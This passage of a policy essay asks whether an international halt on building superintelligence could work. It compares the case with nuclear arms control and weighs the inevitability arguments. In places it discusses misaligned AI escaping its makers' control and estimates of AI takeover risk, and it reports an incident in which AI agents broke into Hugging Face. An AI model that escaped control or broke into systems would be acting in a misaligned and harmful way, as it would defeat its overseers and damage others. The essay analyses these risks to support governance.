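The plans also came later than they might have. In 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. He failed to persuade Roosevelt, who came to suspect that Bohr might be a security risk. Bohr's proposal is a closer parallel than Baruch's to an agreement on superintelligence today, because nobody had the weapon when he made it. The two leaders never tried it, so we can't tell whether it would have worked. Stalin might well have taken the information and kept working on a bomb.

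### Fewer warheads and few new owners

Governments later limited nuclear weapons without giving them up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The number of nuclear states has grown from five in 1964, when China first tested a weapon, to nine today. That is a slow spread for a weapon whose basic science is widely known, although it's hard to tell how much the treaty slowed it.

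Warhead numbers have fallen much further. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world total fell about 83%, from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the fall happened in the 1990s, and the total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outpace dismantlement soon. The number available for use has risen for nine years in a row, to about 9,745, according to *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 2026). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, has expired.

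An 83% cut in warheads doesn't reduce the danger by 83%, because, by Wiesner and York's reasoning, an attacker needs to land only about one warhead on each important target. They counted 50 to 70 large American population centres and another thousand or so smaller ones, and Russia alone still has nearly 1,800 strategic warheads deployed. Kristensen and colleagues say that the nuclear states seem to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, against the spirit of the treaty. Governments have had a known remedy for nuclear war, disarmament, for eighty years and have applied a modest part of it.

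### Schelling's objection to abolition

The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that abolishing nuclear weapons would make the world safer, even if governments did it. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that hardly anyone who called for abolition had asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than a world with some.

Schelling pointed out that nobody had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet within six years a country at war had invented, built and used them. After abolition, governments would still know how to make them, and most former nuclear powers would keep the people and equipment to rebuild. He compared this to Switzerland, which didn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. Inspectors couldn't be sure of finding hidden material either, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his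 refrigerator. A responsible government would therefore assume that others had kept some, and would keep some itself.

If a major war broke out or seemed likely after nuclear disarmament, each side would race to rearm. The first to get a few bombs could use them against its enemy's laboratories, or threaten to unless the enemy surrendered. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, and Schelling thought the temptation to strike first would dominate. He favoured large reductions in nuclear weapons, but he preferred the existing "nuclear quiet" to a world in which former nuclear states worried constantly about a race to rebuild.

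Countries might take longer to rebuild their nuclear weapons than Schelling feared, or even a frightened disarmed world might be safer than one with thousands of missiles on alert. Whether or not these replies are right, governments that abolished nuclear weapons would have to keep choosing not to rebuild them, in peacetime and in war, for as long as anyone knew how.

Nuclear abolition, like a halt to AI, would have to be kept up forever. This weakens a common objection to a halt, since the contrast between the two accepts abolition as a remedy for nuclear weapons. But Schelling's argument is also a warning to supporters of a halt. Companies that stopped just short of superintelligence would still have their chips, researchers and most advanced models, much as a disarmed state would still have its laboratories. In a crisis, governments might be tempted to build superintelligence quickly.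 That temptation would be weaker if the halt left everyone further from being able to build it.

### Differences that make restraint easier with AI

The most important difference in AI's favour is that nobody has built a superintelligence. In 1946 only one side had bombs, so much of the dispute was over who would give up what first, and every possible order favoured somebody. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't require anyone to dismantle an existing arsenal. The leading companies and countries would still lose more than others, because they would give up a lead in chips and models, but giving up a research lead is less immediately dangerous for a country than giving up its only deterrent.

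States keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence. A country that can retaliate after any attack has some protection, which it would lose if it alone disarmed. No country relies on a superintelligence for protection, so a country that agreed not to build one would be no more exposed than before, provided its rivals complied.

Deterrence also has an advantage that AI lacks. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state is sure it can retaliate, whereas they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Apart from the United States and Russia, no nuclear state currently sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads, according to Kristensen and colleagues. So restraint may cost countries less security with AI than with nuclear weapons, but countries that do race have no natural place to stop. (What the winner would gain is a further question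 about the race itself.)

A nuclear bomb also does roughly what its makers intend. It can go off by accident, but it doesn't choose new targets, and the country that builds it mainly has to fear retaliation. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger its own makers even if they had no rivals. This gives every developer a selfish reason to hold back, which no nuclear power had to the same degree. But it only sways developers who believe the danger is real, and those who expect to keep control of the system will see it as enormously valuable.

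### Differences that make restraint harder

Bomb makers need uranium or plutonium, and the 1946 consultants built their plan on that fact. They wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. AI developers need chips, which companies sell worldwide for ordinary purposes. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the nuclear supply chain is easier to control without disrupting industry than the AI supply chain, and that a nuclear test is easier to detect than an advance in AI.

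This difference is real but easy to overstate. Schelling's plutonium would fit in a refrigerator, while the chips for training a frontier model fill very large buildings, so some parts of AI might be easier to inspect than some parts of nuclear disarmament. Scarcity also protected the Americans less than they expected. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union's uranium was so poor that using it quickly would take a revolution in extraction techniques, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Supporters of a halt shouldn't assume that a shortage of chips will last either.

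I think the usefulness of AI is a bigger obstacle to a halt. In the 1940s people hoped atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but hardly anyone depended on it yet. AI was already a major economic technology when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021. Private companies were developing it largely on their own initiative, whereas states had controlled and funded the early nuclear work. A halt would therefore have to restrain governments and also businesses that have customers and investors.

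A halt aimed only at superintelligence would spare existing uses of AI, but it would need a line between safe and dangerous work. The planners of 1946 wanted to draw such a line for nuclear energy by giving power stations "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that such fuel turned out to be technically impossible. A treaty that allows useful AI and forbids dangerous AI could also rely on a separation that is technically impossible.

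People also agree much less about the danger from AI than they did about the danger from nuclear weapons. By the end of 1945 the world knew what an atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima, and the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had publicly declared that there could be no adequate military defence against such weapons. The case that a superintelligence would escape control rests mostly on argument and smaller incidents, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that such risks can seem subtle or fantastic. This makes agreement harder to reach before a disaster.

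Still, the events of 1946 are weak evidence that shared fear leads governments to hold back. Baruch warned in his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that terror had never stopped people from using weapons. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or the race that would follow, and American officials who did fear the bomb thought they could stay ahead. Governments may need to agree on the danger before they hold back, but they also need to believe that their rivals will hold back too.

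The comparison supports the claim that nuclear war and AI both have a known political remedy but no technical one. It also shows that such a remedy may have to be maintained indefinitely, and that governments can know about it for decades without adopting it. It gives much less support to the hope that the world will cope with AI through partial measures, as it has with nuclear weapons. After the plans of 1946 failed, governments could fall back on deterrence and gradual reductions, because a bomb destroys nothing unless someone uses it. There may be no such fallback with a superintelligence that its makers can't control, so an agreement not to build one would have to succeed at the stage where nuclear control failed.

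## How taking development as given makes the problem look technical

The risk from superintelligence can look like a technical problem partly because people have already ruled out an agreement not to build it. Such an agreement would have to succeed where the plans of 1946 failed, so people may give up on one and ask only how to make superintelligence safe. If that is the only question, then alignment is plainly what the world lacks.

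People can agree about how a problem works and still name different bottlenecks, because the bottleneck depends on what they take as given. Suppose a farmer's maize is dying in a drought. If the farmer is set on growing maize, the bottleneck is water, but if the farmer would consider sorghum, which needs less water, it may be seed. Similarly, anyone who assumes that companies will build superintelligence will conclude that the bottleneck is alignment, while anyone who assumes that alignment research will fail will conclude that it is political agreement, and either conclusion may be wrong if its assumption is.

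People sometimes take development as given for tactical reasons. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leahy and Gabe describe talking to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about moratoriums. They write that too many of them thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but judged this infeasible and argued only for what seemed feasible, because they feared being taken less seriously. These people don't deny that a halt would work, but anyone who hears only their public advice will think it isn't an option, which makes it even less feasible.

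### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), set out the options more fully. The three philosophers start from a simple argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either premise turns out false, which can happen in four main ways:

- AI stalls, because the science is too difficult.
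- Society bans research that would make AI powerful enough to be dangerous.
- Powerful AI is aligned, in the weak sense that its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Powerful AI is misaligned, but people reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them.

Alignment is one of four routes to safety, and in two of the others nobody ever builds the dangerous systems. The philosophers also set a lower standard for alignment than most developers do. They count a system as aligned even if it cares only about obscure mathematics, as long as it leaves people alone.

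They treat the four routes as layers of protection, any one of which is enough. The risk is then the chance that all four fail, which they calculate by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives at the first head. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

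The table gives five outlooks from the paper. The last column, which is not in the paper, repeats the calculation with the chance of a ban set to zero.

| Outlook | AI stalls | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk | Risk with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
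| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Ruling out a ban adds about five percentage points to the risk for the person who favors alignment and about twenty for the person who favors a ban, even though the latter gives a ban only a 30% chance. So treating development as inevitable is a fairly harmless simplification for people who trust alignment but a serious mistake for people who don't.

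These figures are examples, and the philosophers don't claim to know the true ones. They mainly conclude that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that AI stalls or society bans it still has to put the chance of alignment or oversight working above 75% to keep the overall risk under 5%.

"Survival" here means lasting a few thousand years without extinction, a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The list of routes may also be incomplete. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested another, in which many superhuman systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the others. Replying to critics in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that their method gives an upper bound on the risk but doubted that the bound was far too high.

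### Their doubts about a ban

Cappelen and colleagues have reservations about a ban. People would have to keep it up over such a long period. A ban that allowed current systems but not AGI would depend on a vague distinction. A ban on all machine learning would be clearer, and a ban on artificial computation, perhaps by outlawing programming languages, would be clearer still, but both would mean giving up far more.

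They also doubt that governments would agree to a ban. They point to familiar obstacles, such as disagreement about the danger and growing dependence on AI, and add that each developer would gain a great deal from success while sharing the risk with everyone else. In their replies, the philosophers imagine that workers' anger about automation leads Europe to ban AI development. The United States and China might carry on, and the prospect of faster economic growth would give any country that did so a strong reason not to join the ban.

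The philosophers see three ways a ban could still come about. Argument might persuade governments, as it eventually persuaded people about chattel slavery. Future AI systems might persuade them. Or an accident might frighten people into a ban, particularly if an AI system had clearly caused it and developers could not easily prevent a repeat by adjusting the system. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills about seven million people a year and has not led to a general ban on what causes it. None of the philosophers' examples of learning from accidents has held a technology back for anything like a thousand years.

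These are good reasons to think a ban unlikely. But the philosophers also raise serious doubts about alignment and oversight, and they still include all of these routes in their calculation. The contrast between AI and other risks leaves out the possibility of a ban.

### Two routes in a formula

For comparing alignment with restraint, two routes are enough. Leave aside the chance that AI stalls, which people can do little about, and count oversight as part of alignment. Let *h* be the chance that a halt holds, and *a* the chance that alignment succeeds without one. Catastrophe happens only if both fail:

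risk = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

With *h* set to zero, the risk is 1 − *a*, and the only way to reduce it is to make alignment more likely to succeed. Taking development as given therefore turns AI risk into a technical problem.

Some invented numbers illustrate what this leaves out. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of holding (*h*) and alignment has a 50% chance of succeeding (*a*), so the risk is 0.95 × 0.5, or 47.5%. Raising *a* by ten points, to 60%, cuts the risk by 9.5 points, while raising *h* by ten points, to 15%, cuts it by 5. Work on alignment looks more useful, though making a halt more likely to hold would still reduce the risk considerably.

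Now suppose that alignment has only a 10% chance of success, which makes the risk 85.5%. Raising *a* by ten points still cuts the risk by 9.5 points, but raising *h* by ten points now cuts it by 9. The two improvements are almost equally valuable, even though a halt is as unlikely as before.

This is because a halt only makes a difference if alignment would have failed. Each percentage point added to *h* therefore cuts the risk by 1 − *a* points, whatever *h* is to begin with. Even if a halt had no chance today, giving it a 10% chance would reduce the risk by 5 points in the first example and 9 in the second. Anyone who dismisses a halt as unlikely has to show that nobody could make it more likely, which is a much stronger claim. MIRI's preference for a ban makes sense by the same arithmetic, because its researchers think alignment is very unlikely to succeed in time.

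### What the formula omits

The formula gives the value of a ten-point change but not how hard the change is to achieve. Ten points of *h* might take an unprecedented treaty while ten points of *a* take a few good research papers, or *a* might be the harder one to change. An old argument for technical work is best understood as a claim about this difference in difficulty. Pace (2018), in *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* (existential risk), advised people to focus on technical solutions because humanity seemed to have a better record of finding them than of finding political ones. He noted that computer science and mathematics seem to progress faster than political theory and international relations, and recommended treating a problem as maths rather than politics whenever it can be framed as either.

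Pace admitted that he had no strong support for this impression. A commenter objected that the argument would apply to any problem, and that the alternative to alignment research is political activism or lobbying, so the slow progress of political theory is irrelevant. The objection seems right, since few people would drop the political advice to stop burning carbon because physics advances faster than diplomacy.

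Spending patterns give a little evidence on the other side. Quick estimates in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* put funding for implementation, such as turning safety ideas into enforceable standards, below 10% of funding for safety research. Work that few people have tried may still offer cheap gains. But implementation may be neglected because it is hard, and most of it doesn't aim at a halt, so the estimates don't settle how much it costs to raise *h* by a point.

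The formula also treats *h* and *a* as separate, although a halt could change the chance that alignment succeeds. A halt that collapsed after a few years would count as a failure, even if researchers had used the time well. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that more time would now be valuable. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more instructive, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He is arguing for *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, but the same reasoning applies to a temporary halt. However, a halt that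 restrained only careful developers could lower *a* by leaving development to careless ones.

Politics affects *a* even without a halt. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with progressively less political will to deal with misalignment. Near the bottom, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for safety work, and in the last situation hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best situation and 75% in the worst. If this one researcher's estimates are even roughly right, much of what people call the technical difficulty of alignment is a shortage of political will, the same shortage that, according to the contrast, holds back the remedies for the *other* risks.

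Another comment on Pace's post gives the example of "oracles", AIs that only answer questions. Researchers had mostly asked whether anyone could confine an oracle more intelligent than its makers. The commenter pointed out that even an oracle that wanted to stay confined would help little if other developers had reasons to let theirs out.

Making AI safer might also make a halt less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technique stops it, nobody is hurt, and nobody feels a need to restrict AI. Ten years later, a stronger system gets past the same technique and destroys humanity. If the 2030 accident had happened, it might have led to a ban. They suggest that more people prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They don't recommend causing accidents, and they accept that preventing a particular one may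 be worth it. The argument is uncomfortable, but it follows from treating a ban as one of the ways people might survive.

### Amodei's reasons against stopping

The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal to Amodei. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws to slow AI development but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely.

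Of these reasons, only the one about authoritarian states bears on whether a halt is feasible. It counts strongly against a halt that binds only democracies, but it would no longer apply if authoritarian states stopped too and others could check that they had. Whether it applies therefore depends on whether those states would join and keep an agreement, which is a political question.

The benefits, by contrast, would be a reason against a halt even if every country were ready to join one. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone might agree that a halt would work and still oppose it because people would die whom medicine could have saved. This is a serious reason, but it concerns what would be lost in a halt.

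His belief that developers can build AI safely is a claim about *a*. If *a* is close to 100%, a halt can remove very little risk and may not be worth its drawbacks. People who use the contrast can't easily make this argument against a halt, because they set AI apart on the grounds that nobody knows how to make it safe. A halt is worth more to them the less confident they are about alignment.

Amodei adds in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently about safety, "we would stop". He evidently thinks of stopping as something his own company can do, but that would not be a halt in the sense of *h*, since other companies and countries could carry on. If Amodei did conclude that nobody could build advanced AI safely, it would make little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first. He would need everyone to stop, and that would be a bad time to begin working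 out how. So even people who share his present confidence have a reason to make a general halt more feasible, in case they are wrong.

Anthropic has partly accepted this. In June 2026 it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on arms-control agreements over intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading companies would have to take part and give credible evidence that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

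*Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) objects instead that a pause cannot work, because governments and companies would have a strong incentive to defect, and nobody could enforce the agreement against a sufficiently powerful government even after catching it defecting. But it also quotes Anthropic's promise to do research and "help build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require". So the company is at least proposing to work on *h*, whatever Amodei thinks its value is now.

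Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and concludes that *how* people build AI matters as well as *whether* they do. By the same reasoning, the chance of a halt depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and Amodei's own choices matter more than most.

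### Whether poor understanding rules out politics

Another possible reason *h* is stuck near zero is that too few people understand the danger. One commenter on Pace's post observed that politicians and the public could see the threat of nuclear war, whereas not even all AI researchers seemed to understand alignment. The commenter thought that this in itself "probably excludes the possibility of a direct political solution". Politicians might still act, the commenter added, if given motives that didn't depend on believing strange claims about saving the world.

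A later reply accepted that poor understanding was an important obstacle, but argued that people can improve it by explaining the problem to researchers, officials and the public. This might also lead to more technical work on safety. If understanding could not be improved, the reply argued, perhaps all effort should go into technical work.

The reply used nuclear war as its example. People could easily see that a bomb would destroy a city, but the main threat to humanity's survival was nuclear winter, the severe cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Nobody had experienced one, so scientists needed models to predict it. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the reply, the discovery influenced Ronald Reagan's and Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions to reduce their arsenals. Scientific work that makes a hidden danger clear enough for politicians to act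 on, as this did, adds to *h*, so technical research and political effort are less separate than the contrast implies.

Amodei's views have shifted in a similar way. In a 2024 interview that Cappelen and colleagues quote, he said that governments can make industries give up profits in an emergency, but "right now, we don't have an emergency", only a line on a graph that "weirdos like me" believed in. By September 2026 he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, and he warns other companies not to dismiss the break-in as one developer's failure.

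This is close to the near miss that the philosophers describe. It changed the mind of someone with real influence over AI development, though it did not persuade him to support a halt. His change of mind makes it hard to argue that people's understanding of the danger is fixed, or that *h* cannot change. But better understanding would remove only one of the obstacles to a ban, since governments and companies that agreed on the danger could still distrust their rivals.

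## Whether advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Some people think a halt would fail even if governments understood the danger and trusted each other, because somebody will build advanced AI sooner or later anyway. If they are right, the chance that a halt holds (*h* in the formula above) is zero and nobody can raise it. But people who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

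- People eventually build whatever is possible.
- If one developer stops, another takes its place.
- The economic and military rewards are too great to refuse.
- Nobody can contain the knowledge of how to build it.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. It also matters whether a claim rules out delay, since people might be able to put off even an inevitable technology for fifty years.

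### People eventually build whatever is possible

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a version of this idea the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring.

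He named two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A ban on superintelligence that held forever would be an example of the second. So anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail is already assuming that it will.

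In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sums up the idea as "If something is doable, eventually somebody will do it." One of his examples is the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although the parts could probably have been made precisely enough in Babbage's day. The example fits the idea, but it also shows that a technology can go unbuilt for more than a century and a half after it becomes possible.

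A person could be practically certain that someone will eventually build superintelligence and still think that a ban would probably hold for half a century. Suppose, for illustration, that under a ban there is a 1% chance each year that somebody builds it anyway. The ban then has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, a 61% chance of lasting fifty, a 37% chance of lasting a hundred, and a less than 0.01% chance of lasting a thousand.

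The yearly chance may also change. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years as institutions grew stronger, there would be about an 82% chance that nobody ever built superintelligence. But Sandberg notes that technological abilities have generally become easier to acquire and more widespread over time. If the same happens with superintelligence, a ban would become harder to keep.

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough to include institutions and even rules for running meetings. Taken literally, then, his conjecture also implies that people will eventually learn how to enforce a ban on superintelligence, if enforcing one is possible. It doesn't specify whether they will learn this before superintelligence is built.

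The completion conjecture would not apply if people stopped all research, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) thinks that this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He thinks it makes sense to give up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as laser methods for enriching uranium. He adds that even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, the timing matters because protective technologies could arrive before the dangerous ones. So if the conjecture is true, people can't abstain from a technology forever, but delaying it could still be useful.

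### If one developer stops, another takes its place

If only one company stopped, others would very plausibly still build advanced AI. Several companies work close to the frontier, and they could hire its researchers and win its customers. The delay would be roughly as long as the company's lead over the next one. If every leading developer had to stop, however, a replacement would have to come from outside the field's main centres, which is harder than people often assume.

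In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger (2023) argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, the cluster typically doesn't simply move to another country. His main example is nuclear power. American regulators made new plants uneconomical, and research seems to have slowed worldwide. Countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. China has an experimental molten salt reactor, but engineers at Oak Ridge in the United States ran a similar and more powerful one from 1965 to 1969.

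Heninger also points out that copying a technology is much easier than inventing it. If followers depend on a leader's published methods, hardware and trained people, they may slow down when the leader stops. This would be evidence against the idea that another developer always steps in, although the history of nuclear power can't show how far this pattern applies to AI. Researchers can work on AI remotely and send a finished system abroad as software, but a newcomer might have trouble getting the hardware, because only one or a few companies can do cutting-edge work at several stages of the chip supply chain.

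Heninger's most speculative example is the Ming dynasty's decision to stop its treasure fleets in the early 1400s. He thinks this delayed colonialism worldwide by about fifty years, though he isn't sure colonialism counts as a technology. Other countries did eventually send out fleets, so the example, if it is a fair one, is of a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

### The rewards are too great to refuse

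At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion and called this sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". That is over 200 times the value of the American stock market in 2025. Unlike the completion conjecture, the claim that nobody can refuse such rewards rules out delay as well as permanent abstention, since it is hard to see why people who could not turn the money down for good would turn it down for a decade.

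It also needs the most evidence. A total for the world doesn't show how much any particular company or country would gain, and people decide on the basis of what they expect to get themselves. The figure also assumes that the developer keeps control of the AGI. (How much winning would be worth to a state that fears its rivals is a matter for the next section.)

People have sometimes turned down very large gains, which counts against the claim, although most of those gains would have gone to the public.

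### Nobody can contain the knowledge

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, told the Senate that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His reasons were that developers have published their algorithms and can send software anywhere "at the press of a button". The US government's attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s gives some support to this view. It used export controls, which Sandberg reports largely failed because code was so easy to move. Secrecy also can't stop others from making the same discovery independently, which is why Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure".

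Knowing how to build something is often not enough to build it. Sandberg notes that governments could not keep the general secrets of nuclear weapons, but they could restrict the materials, processes and key components. AI developers similarly need large numbers of advanced chips, which companies can't send over the internet. Some secrecy has worked too. Since 1952, an American law has let officials keep patents secret on national security grounds. This seems to have kept inventions out of public use, and fewer later inventions built on them even after officials lifted the secrecy.

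Dally was also talking about AI that already exists. Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so that knowledge has not spread. The more serious worry is that better algorithms will let people build dangerous systems with fewer and fewer chips, until a small group could do it unnoticed. Heninger expects this kind of progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. If it slowed but didn't stop, a halt would become harder to maintain each decade. The spread of knowledge would rule out even a short delay only if people were already close to building superintelligence on ordinary computers.

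### How people use the claim

People often treat inevitability as a reason not to discuss limits at all. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies, gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped their statements into themes and found three recurring ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Dally's remark about the genie comes from these hearings. Leach found that industry witnesses used inevitability to argue that laws limiting the spread of AI were neither possible nor desirable.

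Senators used the same language. Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush without law enforcement. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Blumenthal may have been right about Congress, but he spoke as though he were forecasting other people's behaviour, when he could have proposed a law himself.

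Leach points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. These claims are consistent only if the witnesses meant that somebody will build AI anyway and regulation will just determine where. The claim that AI is unstoppable therefore depends on the claim that another developer will always step in.

Leach gives typical quotations without counting how many witnesses made each argument, and is openly critical of the industry. The study shows that people with power over AI policy made this argument, but not how much the argument influenced what Congress did.

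Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, argues that two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, present AGI as the next stage of history, which hides the choices of the companies and investors behind it. Altman's essay goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the coming "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked". In Barkett's view, Altman and Amodei never bring up futures with slower AI or none, and so never argue against them.

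The case is stronger for Altman than for Amodei. Amodei comes closest to a claim of inevitability when he writes that humanity "was already headed" toward democracy and the rule of law, but he presents AI only as a faster way to get there. Barkett also studied only two essays, and says that this kind of reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study of policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The paper also argues that people who fear extinction from AI, people who want to speed it up and people who criticise its present harms all treat its course as fixed. This seems too strong. Someone can believe that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built without believing that it will be built. The paper's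 example of the first group is MIRI, which wants governments to be able to shut AI development down.

### Whether the belief fulfils itself

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine what someone has to assume to be confident that AGI is coming: that non-biological intelligence is possible, that people can recognise it, that long-run history is a reliable guide to the future, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. They argue that technical expertise alone can't establish these assumptions. Forecasts by both believers in rapid progress and sceptics have turned out wrong. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who is sceptical of such forecasts, fitted a curve to internet use that levelled off at around 72%, though he offered the figure as notional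 and accepted that later data could change the curve. Internet use in the United States has since passed 90%.

Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, and advances since then have made it much easier to believe that AGI is possible, but their conclusion doesn't depend on doubting it. They argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company that thinks AGI is coming regardless has a strong reason to get there first, so it raises money and hires researchers. Its rivals take this as further evidence that AGI is coming and do the same, so the race can speed up even if none of them wants it.

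A mistaken belief about the law can also stop a technology. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes how inventors and investors in England left mechanised sawmills undeveloped for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Someone who thinks advanced AI is inevitable can reply that the belief may be true even though it benefits AI companies. Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability helps keep up their valuations, and it also relieves them of some responsibility. But people who gain nothing from the belief hold it too. Hinton had left Google and feared the technology when he called a pause utterly unrealistic. Campaigners for a halt also have their own motives for believing one is feasible.

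Pointing out who profits from the belief that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides doesn't refute it, because a convenient belief can still be true. That reply is less useful against the charge that the belief fulfils itself, since a self-fulfilling belief can also be both convenient and true. In a bank run, depositors who expect their bank to fail may be right, because everyone else expects it too and is taking money out. But the bank wouldn't necessarily fail whatever anyone did, and governments have prevented many runs by guaranteeing deposits. Similarly, companies may be right that their rivals will build AGI, but only because of what they all expect. AGI would then be likely under present conditions, which people can change. Other technologies that people had reasons to build and didn't can help show whether people could change those conditions enough.

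### What people have held back

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm other people. Heninger has investigated three of them in detail, and they appear first in the table below. The table's values for these three come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and the ratings for the other four are rough judgements.

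| Technology | Incentive | How long restraint has lasted | Where it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year for the world by mid-century | Since 1974 | The taboo on research broke in 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Since 1987 in Italy and 2011 in Germany | Other countries kept building plants |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives for covid-19 | Since 1974 | Researchers still ran at least 60 between 1970 and 2018 |
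| Human reproductive cloning | Very low | Since the late 1990s | No confirmed case |
| Editing embryos to make babies | Fairly low so far | About six years after the main editing tool appeared | He Jiankui, 2018 |
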